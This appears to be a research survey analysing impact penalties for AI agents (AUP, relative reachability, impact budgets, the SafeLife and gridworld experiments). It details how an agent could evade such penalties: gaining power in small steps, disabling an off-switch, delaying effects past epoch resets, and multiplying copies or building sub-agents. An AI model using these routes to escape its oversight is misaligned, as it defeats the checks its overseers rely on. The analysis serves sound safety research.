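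A discount factor closer to 1 would catch the slow belts, but in the growth example it can make the summed penalty far too large. At $\gamma = 0.98$ the sum is 0.59, less than a third of the total impact. At 0.99 it is 30, and at 0.996 the disturbance grows faster than the discount shrinks it, so the sum is infinite unless something eventually stops the growth. A discount factor of about 0.988 makes the sum match the total impact for this growth rate and run length, but not for others.

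| How the agent compares each action with the no-op | Summed penalty over 300 steps (total impact 1.88) |
|---|---|
| One step later | 0.30 |
| Nine steps after that | 0.33 |
| 300 steps after that | 5.94 |
| Discounted rollout, $\gamma = 0.98$ | 0.59 |
| Discounted rollout, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 30 |
| All actions at step 300 | 1.88 |

Rollouts can also penalize harmless plans, because they simulate the agent stopping after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but cannot prepare to land in the rollout, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that the agent does not plan to take. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy instead, but leave the details to future work.

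### Undoing a delayed effect

Even a correct sum can give the agent the wrong incentives. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) introduced the example of the shopping agent that, under the stepwise baseline, has no reason to close the front door and save the vase.

Suppose the agent judges opening and closing the door by their effects at the same end date, and the vase is worth 1. Opening the door has a penalty of 1. If the agent leaves it open, the summed penalty and the total impact are both 1. If the agent closes it, the total impact is 0, but the summed penalty is still 1 when only losses count. AUP also counts gains, so saving the vase is penalized as a change from the default, and the sum rises to 2. The summed penalty is never less than the damage, but under AUP the agent gets a lower penalty by letting the vase break.

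The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to the inaction baseline. The designer would stop the agent from undoing useful work by rewarding it in every state where the task remains done, for instance at every step in which a rescued vase is still whole. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent such undoing may also make the agent ignore side effects of the finished task. They add that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown.

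Another way to include growth is to penalize it as it happens. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proves that the size of its "distance-impact penalty", the penalty mentioned earlier whose intermediate terms cancel, depends only on the agent's final impact. With the inaction baseline and no discounting, it would penalize the agent in the growth example for each step's increase in the disturbance, $0.001 + 0.01\,x_t$, and these increases add up to 1.88. The agent can calculate them without forecasting, but it must know what the world would be like had it never acted. Discounting weakens the effect, since at $\gamma = 0.996$ a deviation after 300 steps counts for only 30 per cent of its size. The motive to undo useful work also returns.

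### What the gridworlds tested

Researchers tested these methods in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues combined three baselines with eight variants of the deviation measure. Their agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of future reward for every action in every state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scored them on a scale from 0 (the unsafe behaviour) to 1 (the best possible behaviour).

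Two features of the experiments made it easier for relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline to succeed in the sushi, vase and box worlds. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers also tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each world, and kept the one that did best on a score that included safety and was hidden from the agent. This shows that a good $\beta$ existed, but a designer who doesn't already know what counts as a side effect has no such score for choosing $\beta$.

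Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline in a fourth world, where the agent could disable an off-switch, because their rollout method assumed that actions have predictable outcomes. That assumption was false in this world.

Turner and colleagues used five worlds, each with a different possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Each agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent did not observe this penalty. Each agent learned attainable utilities for its 30 random auxiliary rewards over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, and acted at random in the first 4,000.

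The simplest version, model-free AUP, used only the one-step comparison. It passed four of the tests but failed the off-switch test, called Correction, as expected from the arithmetic of the switch. It left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those settings AUP agents never finished their tasks. The full version passed all five tests. It planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and compared rollouts running to the ninth step. By then the agent that had done nothing was off and the one that had disabled the switch was still on, so the penalty for disabling it was large.

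Turner and colleagues report that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout included the relevant events. That was easy in Correction, because shutdown came after two steps. Nine steps also cover nearly half of a 20-step episode, but less than a thousandth of a 10,000-step run. Naiff and Goel likewise say that the window has to be long enough for delayed effects to appear, so a designer needs some idea of how long the delays are.

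Short episodes are good at exposing a bad incentive. If an agent disables its off-switch in a tiny grid where the penalty should have prevented it, the formula has a fault that a longer run wouldn't remove. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence about long runs, because slow growth barely shows in 20 steps. For the disturbance that grows by 1 per cent per step, the summed penalty after 20 steps is 0.020 and the deviation is 0.022. A researcher who saw only those 20 steps could easily mistake the difference for noise.

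Later work has kept the comparison at the current step. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller AI models. They penalize each action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action in the same state. The penalty includes delayed effects only if the overseers' scores already account for them. After each action, the penalty weight rises if a harmful outcome is observed and falls slightly if not, so it falls while a slowly growing disturbance is still too small for anyone to notice.

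## An agent that gains power one per cent at a time

Under the published version of AUP, an agent can receive only small penalties and still have a large total impact, even without delayed effects, in a closed room where nothing changes unless the agent acts. AUP divides each penalty by SCALE, the attainable utility the agent would have after a no-op, and recomputes SCALE in every state. As the agent gains power, SCALE grows, so each further gain brings a smaller penalty than an equal gain did earlier.

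### Why AUP has a divisor

Without a divisor, multiplying the auxiliary rewards by ten would make the same weight $\lambda$ ten times as strict. Turner and colleagues offer two divisors. One is the penalty for some mild action. They prove that with this divisor, multiplying the auxiliary rewards or adding a constant to them does not change the scaled penalty, a result that Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restates. The other is SCALE, which they used in their experiments and which requires positive auxiliary rewards. SCALE cancels a multiplier but not an added constant. At $\gamma = 0.996$, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 250 to attainable utility. An action that raised attainable utility from 50 to 55, for a penalty of 0.1, would then raise it from 300 to 305, for a penalty of less than 0.02.

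### A thousandfold gain

Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, such as money earned, and doing nothing leaves the agent's attainable utility $V$ unchanged. The figures below apply the published formula to this invented case and leave out $\lambda$. If a single action raises $V$ a thousandfold, the penalty is

$$\frac{|1000V - V|}{V} = 999.$$

If the agent instead raises $V$ by 1 per cent at a time, each step has a penalty of 0.01. It takes about 694 steps to reach a thousand times the starting value, because $1.01^{694} \approx 1000$. The penalties add up to about 6.9.

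Most of the reduction in the total penalty comes from splitting the leap into the first few steps. The penalties sum to 61 for two equal steps and 10 for ten. As the steps shrink, the sum approaches the natural logarithm of the total growth, which is 6.91 for a factor of 1,000. With the default $\lambda$ of 0.67, the agent would need a reward of about 669 to make the single leap worthwhile, but less than 5 for the slow climb.

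The triangle inequality doesn't prevent this gradual gain in power because it requires every step to be measured in the same unit. The first step adds one hundredth of the starting value to $V$, while the last adds almost ten times the starting value for the same penalty of 0.01.

If the summed penalty is $P$, attainable utility still can't have grown by more than a factor of $e^P$. A sum of 0.1 therefore rules out growth of more than about 10.5 per cent. But a sum of 20 allows growth by a factor of about 485 million, and over 10,000 steps an agent reaches that sum with an average penalty of only 0.002 per step.

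Losses have the opposite problem, because the total penalty is higher when they happen gradually. Losing 99.9 per cent of $V$ in one action incurs a penalty of about 1, while losing the same amount in steps of 1 per cent of what remains incurs a total penalty of about 6.9. An agent that should hand back its resources at the end of a job therefore has a reason to drop them all at once.

With several auxiliary rewards, a gain in one also lowers the penalty for reducing the others. Suppose there are ten, each with an attainable utility of 1, so SCALE is 10. Reducing nine of them to zero has a penalty of 0.9. If the agent first raises the tenth to 991 in small steps, for a summed penalty of about 4.6, SCALE becomes 1,000. Reducing the other nine to zero then has a penalty of only 0.009.

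How much penalty an agent can avoid by gaining power gradually depends on the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues used random rewards between 0 and 1, so at their discount factor attainable utility could not exceed 250. An agent that starts at 125 can at most double it, for a total penalty of 1 if it does so in one action or 0.69 if it takes many small ones. The difference between these penalties becomes large only if attainable utility starts very low or has no practical ceiling, as when the reward is money.

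The penalty also depends on how far ahead the agent can see. Attainable utility should already include any gain that the agent knows it could make later. If doing nothing merely delays such a gain by one step, the penalty for taking it now is at most $1/\gamma - 1$, or 0.004, however large the gain is. This is the same as the penalty for disabling the off-switch. The figure of 999 therefore applies only to a gain that the agent must take now or lose, or one that its estimates had missed. If the agent has perfect foresight, its attainable utility can rise by at most 0.4 per cent per step. A slow thousandfold gain then takes at least 1,724 steps, and the penalties again add up to about 6.9.

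### A fixed unit

The simplest fix is to divide every penalty by the same number, such as the attainable utility at the start of the run. The penalties for the thousandfold gain then sum to 999 whether the agent makes it in one action or in hundreds, and the penalties for the loss sum to about 1 either way. The triangle inequality applies again, so in this closed room the sum can't be less than the total impact.

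Turner's 2018 version of AUP did something close to this. It divided each penalty by the penalty for making one paperclip, which also set the size of an impact budget. The agent re-estimated the paperclip penalty at each step but always used the smallest non-zero value so far. Suppose that making a paperclip always changes attainable utility by 0.1 per cent. As the agent gains power, the newest estimate rises but the smallest stays the same, so the thousandfold gain counts as 999,000 paperclips by either route.

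The rule doesn't help with losses, because the smallest estimate falls along with the agent's power. Losing 99.9 per cent of its power in one action amounts to 999 paperclips, but losing it gradually amounts to about 6,900. The divisor also never rises again, so if the agent once underestimates the effect of a paperclip by a factor of ten, all its later penalties are ten times too large. This errs on the side of safety, but it could leave the agent unable to do its job.

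With a divisor that never changes, the designer also has to find a suitable $\lambda$ by trial and error. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used AUP without SCALE in SafeLife, a game in which an agent moves among patterns of living cells and can damage them. They tuned their settings on one of the four tasks, and raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. On that task, agents with a final $\lambda$ of 0.1 earned an average reward of 30.9, almost as much as the 31.4 earned without any penalty. With a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 the reward fell to 12.1, and with a $\lambda$ of 5 it was zero. At high values the agents stopped moving. The same settings also worked on the other three tasks, but these were variations on one game.

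A fixed unit can also become outdated for innocent reasons. Suppose an owner gives an agent the keys to a workshop, which raises its attainable utility a thousandfold. The penalty for a routine job that changes attainable utility by 0.1 per cent then rises from 0.001 to 1. The owner would have to reset the unit before the agent could do any work, and an agent that could influence the reset could get around the penalty.

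Another option is to penalize changes in the natural logarithm of attainable utility. The penalties for the thousandfold gain would then add up to 6.9 whether the agent took one action or many, so it would have no reason to go slowly. But that total is only ten times the penalty for a doubling, which seems far too small if the aim is to stop an agent from becoming vastly more powerful.

### What discounting does to the sum

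All these sums count every penalty in full, but the agent discounts later ones. For an agent that gains 1 per cent per step under the published formula, the discounted penalties add up to 2.5 at $\gamma = 0.996$, even if they continue forever. If the agent could keep growing at this rate for 10,000 steps, its attainable utility would rise by a factor of about $10^{43}$, and the discounted sum would still be below 2.5.

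This doesn't make the agent more reckless later in the run, because it discounts rewards at the same rate. If an action at step 1,000 has a reward of 1 and a weighted penalty of 2, both shrink to 2 per cent of their original values, and the action is still not worth taking. The balance changes only when the reward and the penalty arrive at different times. If the agent can collect a reward now for work that is penalised 1,000 steps later, it counts almost none of the penalty when it decides whether to do the work.

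The discounted sum describes the agent's incentives, but a designer can't treat it as a limit on total impact. A fixed unit helps here too, because the penalty for each 1 per cent gain then grows by 1 per cent per step, faster than the discount shrinks it. Over the 694 steps of the thousandfold gain, the discounted sum is about 102, compared with 2.3 under the published formula.

### Turner's revisions for very capable agents

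In 2020, Turner proposed a series of changes to AUP for agents much more intelligent than people. One concern was that such an agent could gain power without changing its attainable utility for the auxiliary rewards. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is switched on. The agent could build a machine that restricts it whenever it pursues survival for its own sake. Its ability to pursue its real task could then grow without limit while its measured ability to survive stayed the same.

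Turner therefore replaced the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward $R$. An agent seeks power to get more $R$, so the penalty should apply to changes in its ability to get $R$. This closes the loophole but doesn't change the penalty for gradual gains. As long as the divisor is the current attainable utility, each 1 per cent gain has a penalty of 0.01, and the penalties for a thousandfold gain still add up to 6.9. A second change, which leaves the current step's reward out of the comparison, doesn't affect the example either.

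The third change was a new divisor. Turner had noticed that the old one reduces the penalty as the agent becomes more powerful, and argued that the last gains are often the most worrying. An agent might go from 50 to 90 per cent of the maximum attainable utility by being more useful to its designers, but going from 90 to 99 per cent probably means taking power away from people. The old formula gives the first rise a penalty of 0.8 and the second a penalty of only 0.1. The new divisor is the amount the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step instead of taking its best action. Turner also stopped penalizing losses, so the revised penalty is

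$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s_\varnothing)]\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $s_a$ is the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ the state after a no-op.

The revised penalty is roughly the share of the available gain that the agent takes. If the agent can raise attainable utility by at most 1 per cent per step and does so each time, every step has a penalty of about 1 before weighting. The thousandfold gain takes about 700 steps, so its total penalty is about 700. If a single action can achieve the whole gain, that action also has a penalty of only about 1. The revision therefore reverses the incentive, favouring one large gain over many small ones.

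Gaining power slowly can still carry a small penalty if the agent passes up an action that would gain it much more. If the agent gains 1 per cent at each step when the best action would gain a hundred times as much, the penalty for each step is again about 0.01.

| Penalty, before weighting by $\lambda$ | Thousandfold gain in one action | Same gain in 694 steps | Loss of 99.9 per cent in one action | Same loss in 694 steps |
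|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AUP | 999 | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Fixed unit | 999 | 999 | 1 | 1 |
| Own reward, old divisor | 999 | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Final revision, taking the best action | 1 | about 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Final revision, with a gain 100 times larger available | 0.01 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

A commenter on the proposal suggested a similar problem, that an agent might concentrate its gains in a few steps when an exceptionally good option lowers the penalty for other gains. Turner replied that limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 might prevent this, and that researchers could test for it. He also acknowledged that the divisor was the only revision that didn't follow directly from the idea of penalizing power.

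This problem affects Turner's plan for choosing $\lambda$, which is to start with a very strict penalty and relax it slowly until the agent does something useful. Turner proved that this is safe if catastrophic plans have a sufficiently larger total discounted penalty than reasonable ones, for example ten times larger. In the table, a catastrophic leap has a penalty of 1, but a harmless plan that takes the best action three times in a row could have a penalty of 3, so the condition fails.

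Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, calculated the penalty under the final revision for an agent that always takes the best action in a predictable world. It is $\lambda/\gamma$ at every step, whether or not the agent is gaining power in any ordinary sense. Shah concluded that the total is infinite and the agent can never settle into its best policy. However, that total does not discount the penalties. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.996$, they add up to about $250\lambda$, which a large enough reward could outweigh.

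Shah also considered a constant divisor in a world that changes only when the agent acts. If the agent never does worse than a no-op, the discounted penalties amount to a regular penalty proportional to its current attainable utility. This discourages the agent from holding great power for long, however slowly it gained that power. Shah thought this was closer to telling an agent to settle for a good enough result than to limiting its impact.

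### The dispute over the agent's own reward

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, objected to using the agent's own reward at all. Designers want an impact penalty because they expect the task reward to leave out things that people value. Random auxiliary rewards have a reasonable chance of covering some of these things, but the task reward by assumption doesn't. Krakovna also expected the task and the penalty to conflict directly, so that the agent would either do nothing or just maximize its reward, depending on $\lambda$.

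Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape. If the resulting pandemic doesn't help it design more viruses, its attainable utility doesn't rise and it receives no penalty, but it would receive one for reading a biology textbook. The summed penalty can therefore be zero while most people on Earth die, and neither a fixed unit nor smaller steps would change that.

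Turner replied that the revisions had a narrower purpose. They rest on the conjecture that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power. If that is right, removing the incentive to gain power removes the main danger, even if the agent still breaks vases. Turner agreed that the approach would be quite unsuitable for SafeLife, where the concern is damage to patterns. Krakovna doubted the conjecture because pandemics and accidental nuclear war can be catastrophic without anybody taking over the world.

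They also disagreed about how much the one available experiment showed. In the small off-switch world, the agent with the one-step version of AUP disabled the switch whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less, while the agent with the final revision did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less. Krakovna called this far from sufficient, and Turner accepted that the method lacked thorough validation. An episode of a few steps can't show whether an agent would gain power over hundreds of steps. Krakovna proposed a test in which an agent could only put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. The revised penalty would pass if some value of $\lambda$ produced the first outcome.

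Turner later conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments that the equations didn't work as well as hoped. Stuart Armstrong had also found that an agent could still escape the penalty by building another agent. Turner remained slightly more optimistic about using the agent's own reward for superintelligent systems, but thought that returning to random rewards or using a different baseline might also help.

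## An impact budget that starts afresh each period

With a fixed unit, a designer can add up penalties from different steps, but still has to decide how large the total may be. Most penalty formulas set no limit, so the agent can have any amount of impact as long as its reward outweighs the penalty.

### A price and a cap

Suppose a factory robot earns a reward of 1 for each round of repairs, and the weighted penalty for a round is 0.8. The robot gains 0.2 from each round, so it keeps going. The penalties add up to 8 after ten rounds and 800 after a thousand. If the designer raises the penalty weight $\lambda$ by more than a quarter, the penalty for each round exceeds the reward and the robot does nothing, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it do ten rounds and then stop.

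The 2019 version of AUP works this way. Turner and colleagues describe $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified, and suggest lowering it until the agent becomes effective. Neither idea depends on how long the agent will run. Overman and Bayati adjust $\lambda$ during the run to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but even at a low rate, these outcomes add up over a long run. Discounting doesn't limit the total either, because at each step the agent ignores the penalties it has already received.

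A cap directly limits a plan's total impact penalty. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), which Turner posted under a username, compares a cap with a rule that subtracts a scaled penalty from utility. Let $u$ be a plan's utility, $I$ its total impact penalty and $A$ the allowance. Under the cap, the agent picks the plan with the highest $u$ among those with $I \le A$, while under the subtraction rule it picks the plan with the highest $u - I/A$.

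Donald Hobson, a commenter, preferred a cap on impact to a penalty subtracted from utility. He argued that if an AI finds a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ and a utility of $10^{1000}$, the penalty would not stop the AI from carrying it out, and the plan probably involves taking over the universe. Turner replied that utility in this setting lies between 0 and 1. The penalty therefore acts as a cap. A plan can gain at most 1 in utility, so a plan with $I/A$ above 1 scores below zero, and an agent that can do nothing without a penalty will never choose it.

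### A thousand paperclips

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner's 2018 post, builds a budget on this principle. The agent's goal is a utility function that gives every possible history a value between 0 and 1. The auxiliary utilities have the same range and their weights sum to at most 1, so the penalty for a single action can't exceed 1.

The impact unit is the penalty for making one paperclip. An agent could loosen its own budget by making the unit larger, so any action it expects to have this effect gets a scaled penalty of 1.01, just enough to rule it out. If the unit is zero, every action except the no-op gets the same penalty.

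Finally, the designer chooses a whole number $N$, the budget in paperclips. The agent values a plan of actions $a_t, \dots, a_{t+n}$ that leads to the history $h$ at

$$u'(h) = u(h) - \sum_{k=0}^{n} \frac{\text{PENALTY}(a_{t+k})}{N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}}.$$

If a plan's scaled penalties add up to more than 1, the plan has a negative value, since $u$ is at most 1. Doing nothing has no penalty and a utility of at least 0, so the agent never chooses such a plan, even if each penalty is small. It also never takes a single action with a scaled penalty above 1, because later actions can only add to the total penalty.

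Turner illustrates this with an agent that wants the floor painted and can either knock over a bucket of paint or walk through a one-way door into a closet. The penalty covers four equally weighted auxiliary goals: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in the closet and being outside it. $N$ is 1 and the unit is 0.5. Spilling the paint makes an unpainted floor unattainable, for a penalty of 0.25, or 0.5 after scaling. The agent gains a utility of 1 from the painted floor, so this plan is worth 0.5. Entering the closet first would make two of the four auxiliary goals unattainable and gain nothing, for a value of −1, so the agent spills the paint and stops.

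In a second example with the same budget, the agent is 95 per cent sure that a person will switch it off. Disabling the switch would restore its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal, which gives a penalty of 0.95. Scaling raises this to 1.9, so the agent leaves the switch alone however useful staying on would be.

### Carrying penalties forward

The formula so far counts only the penalties in the agent's current plan. In Turner's example, the agent expects pressing a button to yield a utility of 0.5 for a scaled penalty of 0.1, so a press is worth 0.4. If the first press yields nothing, the next also appears to be worth 0.4, because the formula no longer counts the first penalty. The agent never plans more than five presses at a time, but it may keep pressing indefinitely.

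Turner's remedy is to subtract all past penalties from the value of every plan except the plan to do nothing from now on. If that plan were not exempt, the subtraction would leave the order of the plans unchanged. With the exemption, any further action has to make up for all past penalties. The second press is now worth 0.3, the fourth 0.1 and the fifth nothing, and the agent refuses a sixth.

The exemption can also make an agent stop too early. Suppose a job consists of ten repairs, each worth a utility of 0.1 with a scaled penalty of 0.08. At the start, doing all ten is worth 0.2, more than any shorter plan. After three repairs, finishing is still worth 0.2, but stopping is worth 0.3, because the agent keeps the utility it has earned and the past penalties no longer count. Turner proved that the value of an active plan stays the same as the agent carries it out, if the unit doesn't change,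 but the value of stopping can still rise above it. Stopping early errs on the side of safety, and the problem doesn't arise if the job is worth nothing until the agent finishes it.

### Fifty-two weeks and twenty copies

Turner divides time into epochs and resets the running total of past penalties at the start of each one. The argument from bounded utility then applies to each epoch separately, so an agent can use up to $K$ impact budgets over $K$ epochs, and $M$ copies with separate totals can use up to $M$ times as much.

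Whether an agent uses each new budget depends on how the designer scores its goal. If one utility function covers the agent's entire history, an agent that finished its job in the first epoch gains nothing by acting in the second, unless the first attempt failed or its results wore off. But an owner with continuing work would probably score each epoch separately, which lets the agent gain a full utility of 1 in every epoch.

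If the factory robot's penalty for making one paperclip is 0.00001 and $N$ is 1,000, its budget is 0.01 per epoch, which here lasts a week. A completed round of repairs has a utility of 1 and a total penalty of 0.008, the same as making 800 paperclips. A second round in the same week would add no utility, so the robot does one round and stops. No choice of $\lambda$ could achieve this with a per-action penalty alone.

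| | Summed penalty allowed | Summed penalty used |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, one week | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| One robot, 52 weeks | 0.52 | 0.416 |
| Twenty copies, one week | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Twenty copies, 52 weeks | 10.4 | 8.32 |

Attainable utilities lie between 0 and 1, so total impact can never exceed 1, and an allowance of 10.4 does not limit it. The actual impact may be far smaller, since the sum also counts changes that later cancel, but the budget no longer guarantees that. To hold all twenty copies to a total of 0.01 for the year, the owner would have to divide 1,000 paperclips among 1,040 weekly accounts. Each account would get less than one paperclip, so no robot could repair anything.

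Turner suggested much longer epochs, for example 100 years, so a single agent might never reach a reset. Its budget would then have to cover a century of work. In the factory, the largest possible penalty for a single action is 1, or 100,000 paperclips. The penalties for the robot's repairs add up to that much in 125 weeks. A budget that covers more than 125 weeks of repairs would therefore allow any single action on the first day, however drastic.

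Budgets for the resources that AI agents consume can have a similar structure. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), an agent uses up part of its budget of steps, tool calls or tokens on each turn and gets a new budget for each new task. Resetting the budget is reasonable for computing resources, whose use an owner can also control by assigning fewer tasks, but side effects remain after the task ends.

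### Waiting for the end of an epoch

Turner listed the end of the epoch as one of the method's flaws. The 2018 penalty is the larger of two figures, one for an action's immediate effect on attainable utility and one for its effect by the end of the plan. The second figure covers less of the future as the epoch runs out, so an agent could lower its penalty by waiting.

Something similar happened in one of Turner's gridworlds, where an agent has to reach a goal without running over a dog. The penalty is calculated as if the agent might stop after any action, and stopping in the dog's path would have an impact. The agent therefore waited until near the end of its plan, when it had little time left to stand in the way. This was harmless, but it shows that the agent times its actions to reduce the penalty.

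An endless epoch isn't a solution, because Turner expected that the long-term effect of making one paperclip would then shrink to zero, leaving the agent without a unit of impact. A window that always extends the same distance ahead seemed dynamically inconsistent. Turner also considered having people commit to shutting down any agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts to act. The agent is penalized heavily for changing its own chance of being shut down, so it would have a reason not to wait. Turner left open how far to trust this.

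The agent might also use some mechanism to delay an impact until the epoch is over, which Turner calls impact shunting. Intent verification, the proposed check on actions that don't help the agent's goal, should catch an agent building such a mechanism. It wouldn't catch waiting, because it doesn't test the no-op. It also wouldn't catch a useful action with a slow side effect. For example, the robot might serve its goal by cleaning machine parts with a solvent that corrodes the drains a year later. By the time the drains fail, the corrosion is part of the baseline, so it doesn't count against the new epoch's budget.

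An agent can also use one budget on the last day of an epoch and another on the first day of the next. In the factory, that allows 2,000 paperclips in two days.

### One penalty for an AI's whole existence

A designer can avoid resets by making a single comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is the AI's goal, $R$ measures its impact and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. They require $u$ to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while $R$ has none. If $u$ lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has almost no impact, the AI won't accept an $R$ much above $1/\mu$. The arithmetic is the same as Turner's, but $R$ compares the world in which the AI runs with the world in which nobody managed to turn it on. There are no steps to add up and no account to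 reset.

To give the second world a definite probability, the designers send the signal that starts the AI through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, for instance by passing it through an unstable gas. The baseline is what would follow if the signal failed. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that people would probably just try again. The baseline would then contain the same AI, started a little later, and whatever it would have done on the second attempt wouldn't count as impact. They refer to methods for making an AI disregard such attempts but don't work them out.

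The single penalty therefore limits the impact of only one deployment. If a company starts twenty such AIs one after another, the baseline for the twentieth includes everything the first nineteen did, and each AI has its own limit of about $1/\mu$. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together.

### How fast to raise an allowance

Nobody knows the right $\mu$ or $N$ in advance. Armstrong and Levinstein considered it unsafe to start with a strict penalty and relax it until the AI becomes useful. A designer might relax the penalty a million times without result, and the next step might skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. They also feared that there might be no safe range, because even the news that the AI had done something could change economic policy or the future of AI.

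Turner's 2020 theorems give conditions under which a safe range exists and is wide enough to find. As the allowance $A$ rises, a plan with more utility and more impact overtakes a more modest one when $A$ exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. Suppose every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least $I_{cat}$, satisfactory plans have an impact of at most $I_{sat}$, and the utilities of satisfactory plans run from $u_{low}$ to $u_{high}$. With utility between 0 and 1, the agent will have reached a satisfactory plan by $A = I_{sat}/(u_{high} - u_{low})$, and it can't choose a catastrophe before $A = I_{cat}$. TurnTrout calls the range $\alpha$-buffered if the second figure is at least $1+\alpha$ times the first:

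$$\frac{I_{cat}}{I_{sat}}\,(u_{high} - u_{low}) \ge 1 + \alpha.$$

If catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of satisfactory plans, and the utilities of satisfactory plans differ by 0.3, the ratio is 3 and $\alpha$ is 2. A sharper version of the theorem, with $u_{low}$ at 0.4, raises the ratio to 4.5. By the post's formula, $\alpha$ is then 3.5, although the post gives it as 4.5. Under a hard cap, the ratio would be 10.

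The buffer is relative, so a designer can't use it to choose a starting allowance. An initial allowance of 1 could already be catastrophic if the unit is large. Turner again uses the paperclip, proposing that the designer start with the impact of making one paperclip and raise the allowance by that amount each time. No increase then more than doubles the allowance, so a ratio of 2 is enough to prevent the designer from skipping the safe range.

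These theorems compare plans for one agent in one starting situation. But each trial of a new allowance is also a deployment, and its effects remain. A designer who runs the agent at every allowance from 1 to 1,000 paperclips permits a total of 500,500, although the agent may do nothing in most of those runs. Doubling the allowance each time reaches 1,024 in eleven runs and permits only 2,047 in total, but it needs the same ratio of 2. Running many copies after the search causes a similar problem. If a catastrophe has ten times the impact of a satisfactory plan, the penalties for ten copies that each carry out a satisfactory plan can add up to the penalty for the catastrophe.

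In 2019, Turner and colleagues allowed for repeated deployment. They describe reward design as a game of many rounds, in which people correct the reward after seeing how the agent behaves. The penalty is meant to keep the agent able to pursue the corrected goal in later rounds. However, their formula does not carry penalties over from one round to the next.

Turner also agrees with a colleague, Abram, who warned that gradually raising $N$ invites abuse by greedy people. Turner still preferred raising $N$ gradually to a method in which nobody knows beforehand how much impact the agent may have. But an owner who would hesitate to raise $N$ from 1,000 to 20,000 can allow the same total penalty by starting twenty copies, each with the original budget.

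## Two tests over long runs

Most of the calculations so far apply published formulas to invented cases. Two experiments show how agents behaved over longer runs with a penalty on each action. In 2020, AUP agents played a game with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and researchers scored the damage at the end. In 2026, researchers used an AUP-style penalty to restrain language models and raised the penalty's weight after each harm they observed.

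### A game full of fragile patterns

Turner and colleagues tested AUP without SCALE in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019, *SafeLife 1.0*). Conway's game is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. All other cells stay as they are. Under these rules, a small disturbance can set off a long chain of changes.

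The agent walks through the grid and can create or destroy live cells next to it. In some tasks it earns three points for each live cell it adds to a marked area, and in others one point for each red cell it removes. The levels also contain fragile green patterns. These don't affect the reward, and an agent in a hurry tends to break them. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

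Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by running a copy of the level in which the agent never acts, for as many steps as the episode lasted. They calculate how far the green cells would have to move to turn one level's final arrangement into the other's, adding a fixed amount for each cell that has to appear or vanish. The copy is the inaction baseline, so the score measures total impact, at least on green cells. They never show the agent this score, and they would consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty aimed at green cells.

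They also tried a simple penalty of their own, which penalizes the agent for each cell that changes from its starting state and reverses the penalty if the cell changes back. The running total is therefore always proportional to the number of cells that differ from the start. But when the level changes by itself, the total also counts changes the agent didn't cause. In a task where agents had to remove red cells from levels with spawners, a moderate penalty reduced damage to green patterns only from 28 to 23 per cent of the possible maximum. Disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9 to 91 per cent, because the agents had an incentive to destroy whatever the spawners produced.

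### One auxiliary reward, learned from the screen

A SafeLife level has billions of states, far too many for an agent to learn a reward that assigns a random value to each. Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each screen into a single number. That number, which has no intended meaning, served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned the attainable utility for it. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus

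$$\lambda\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

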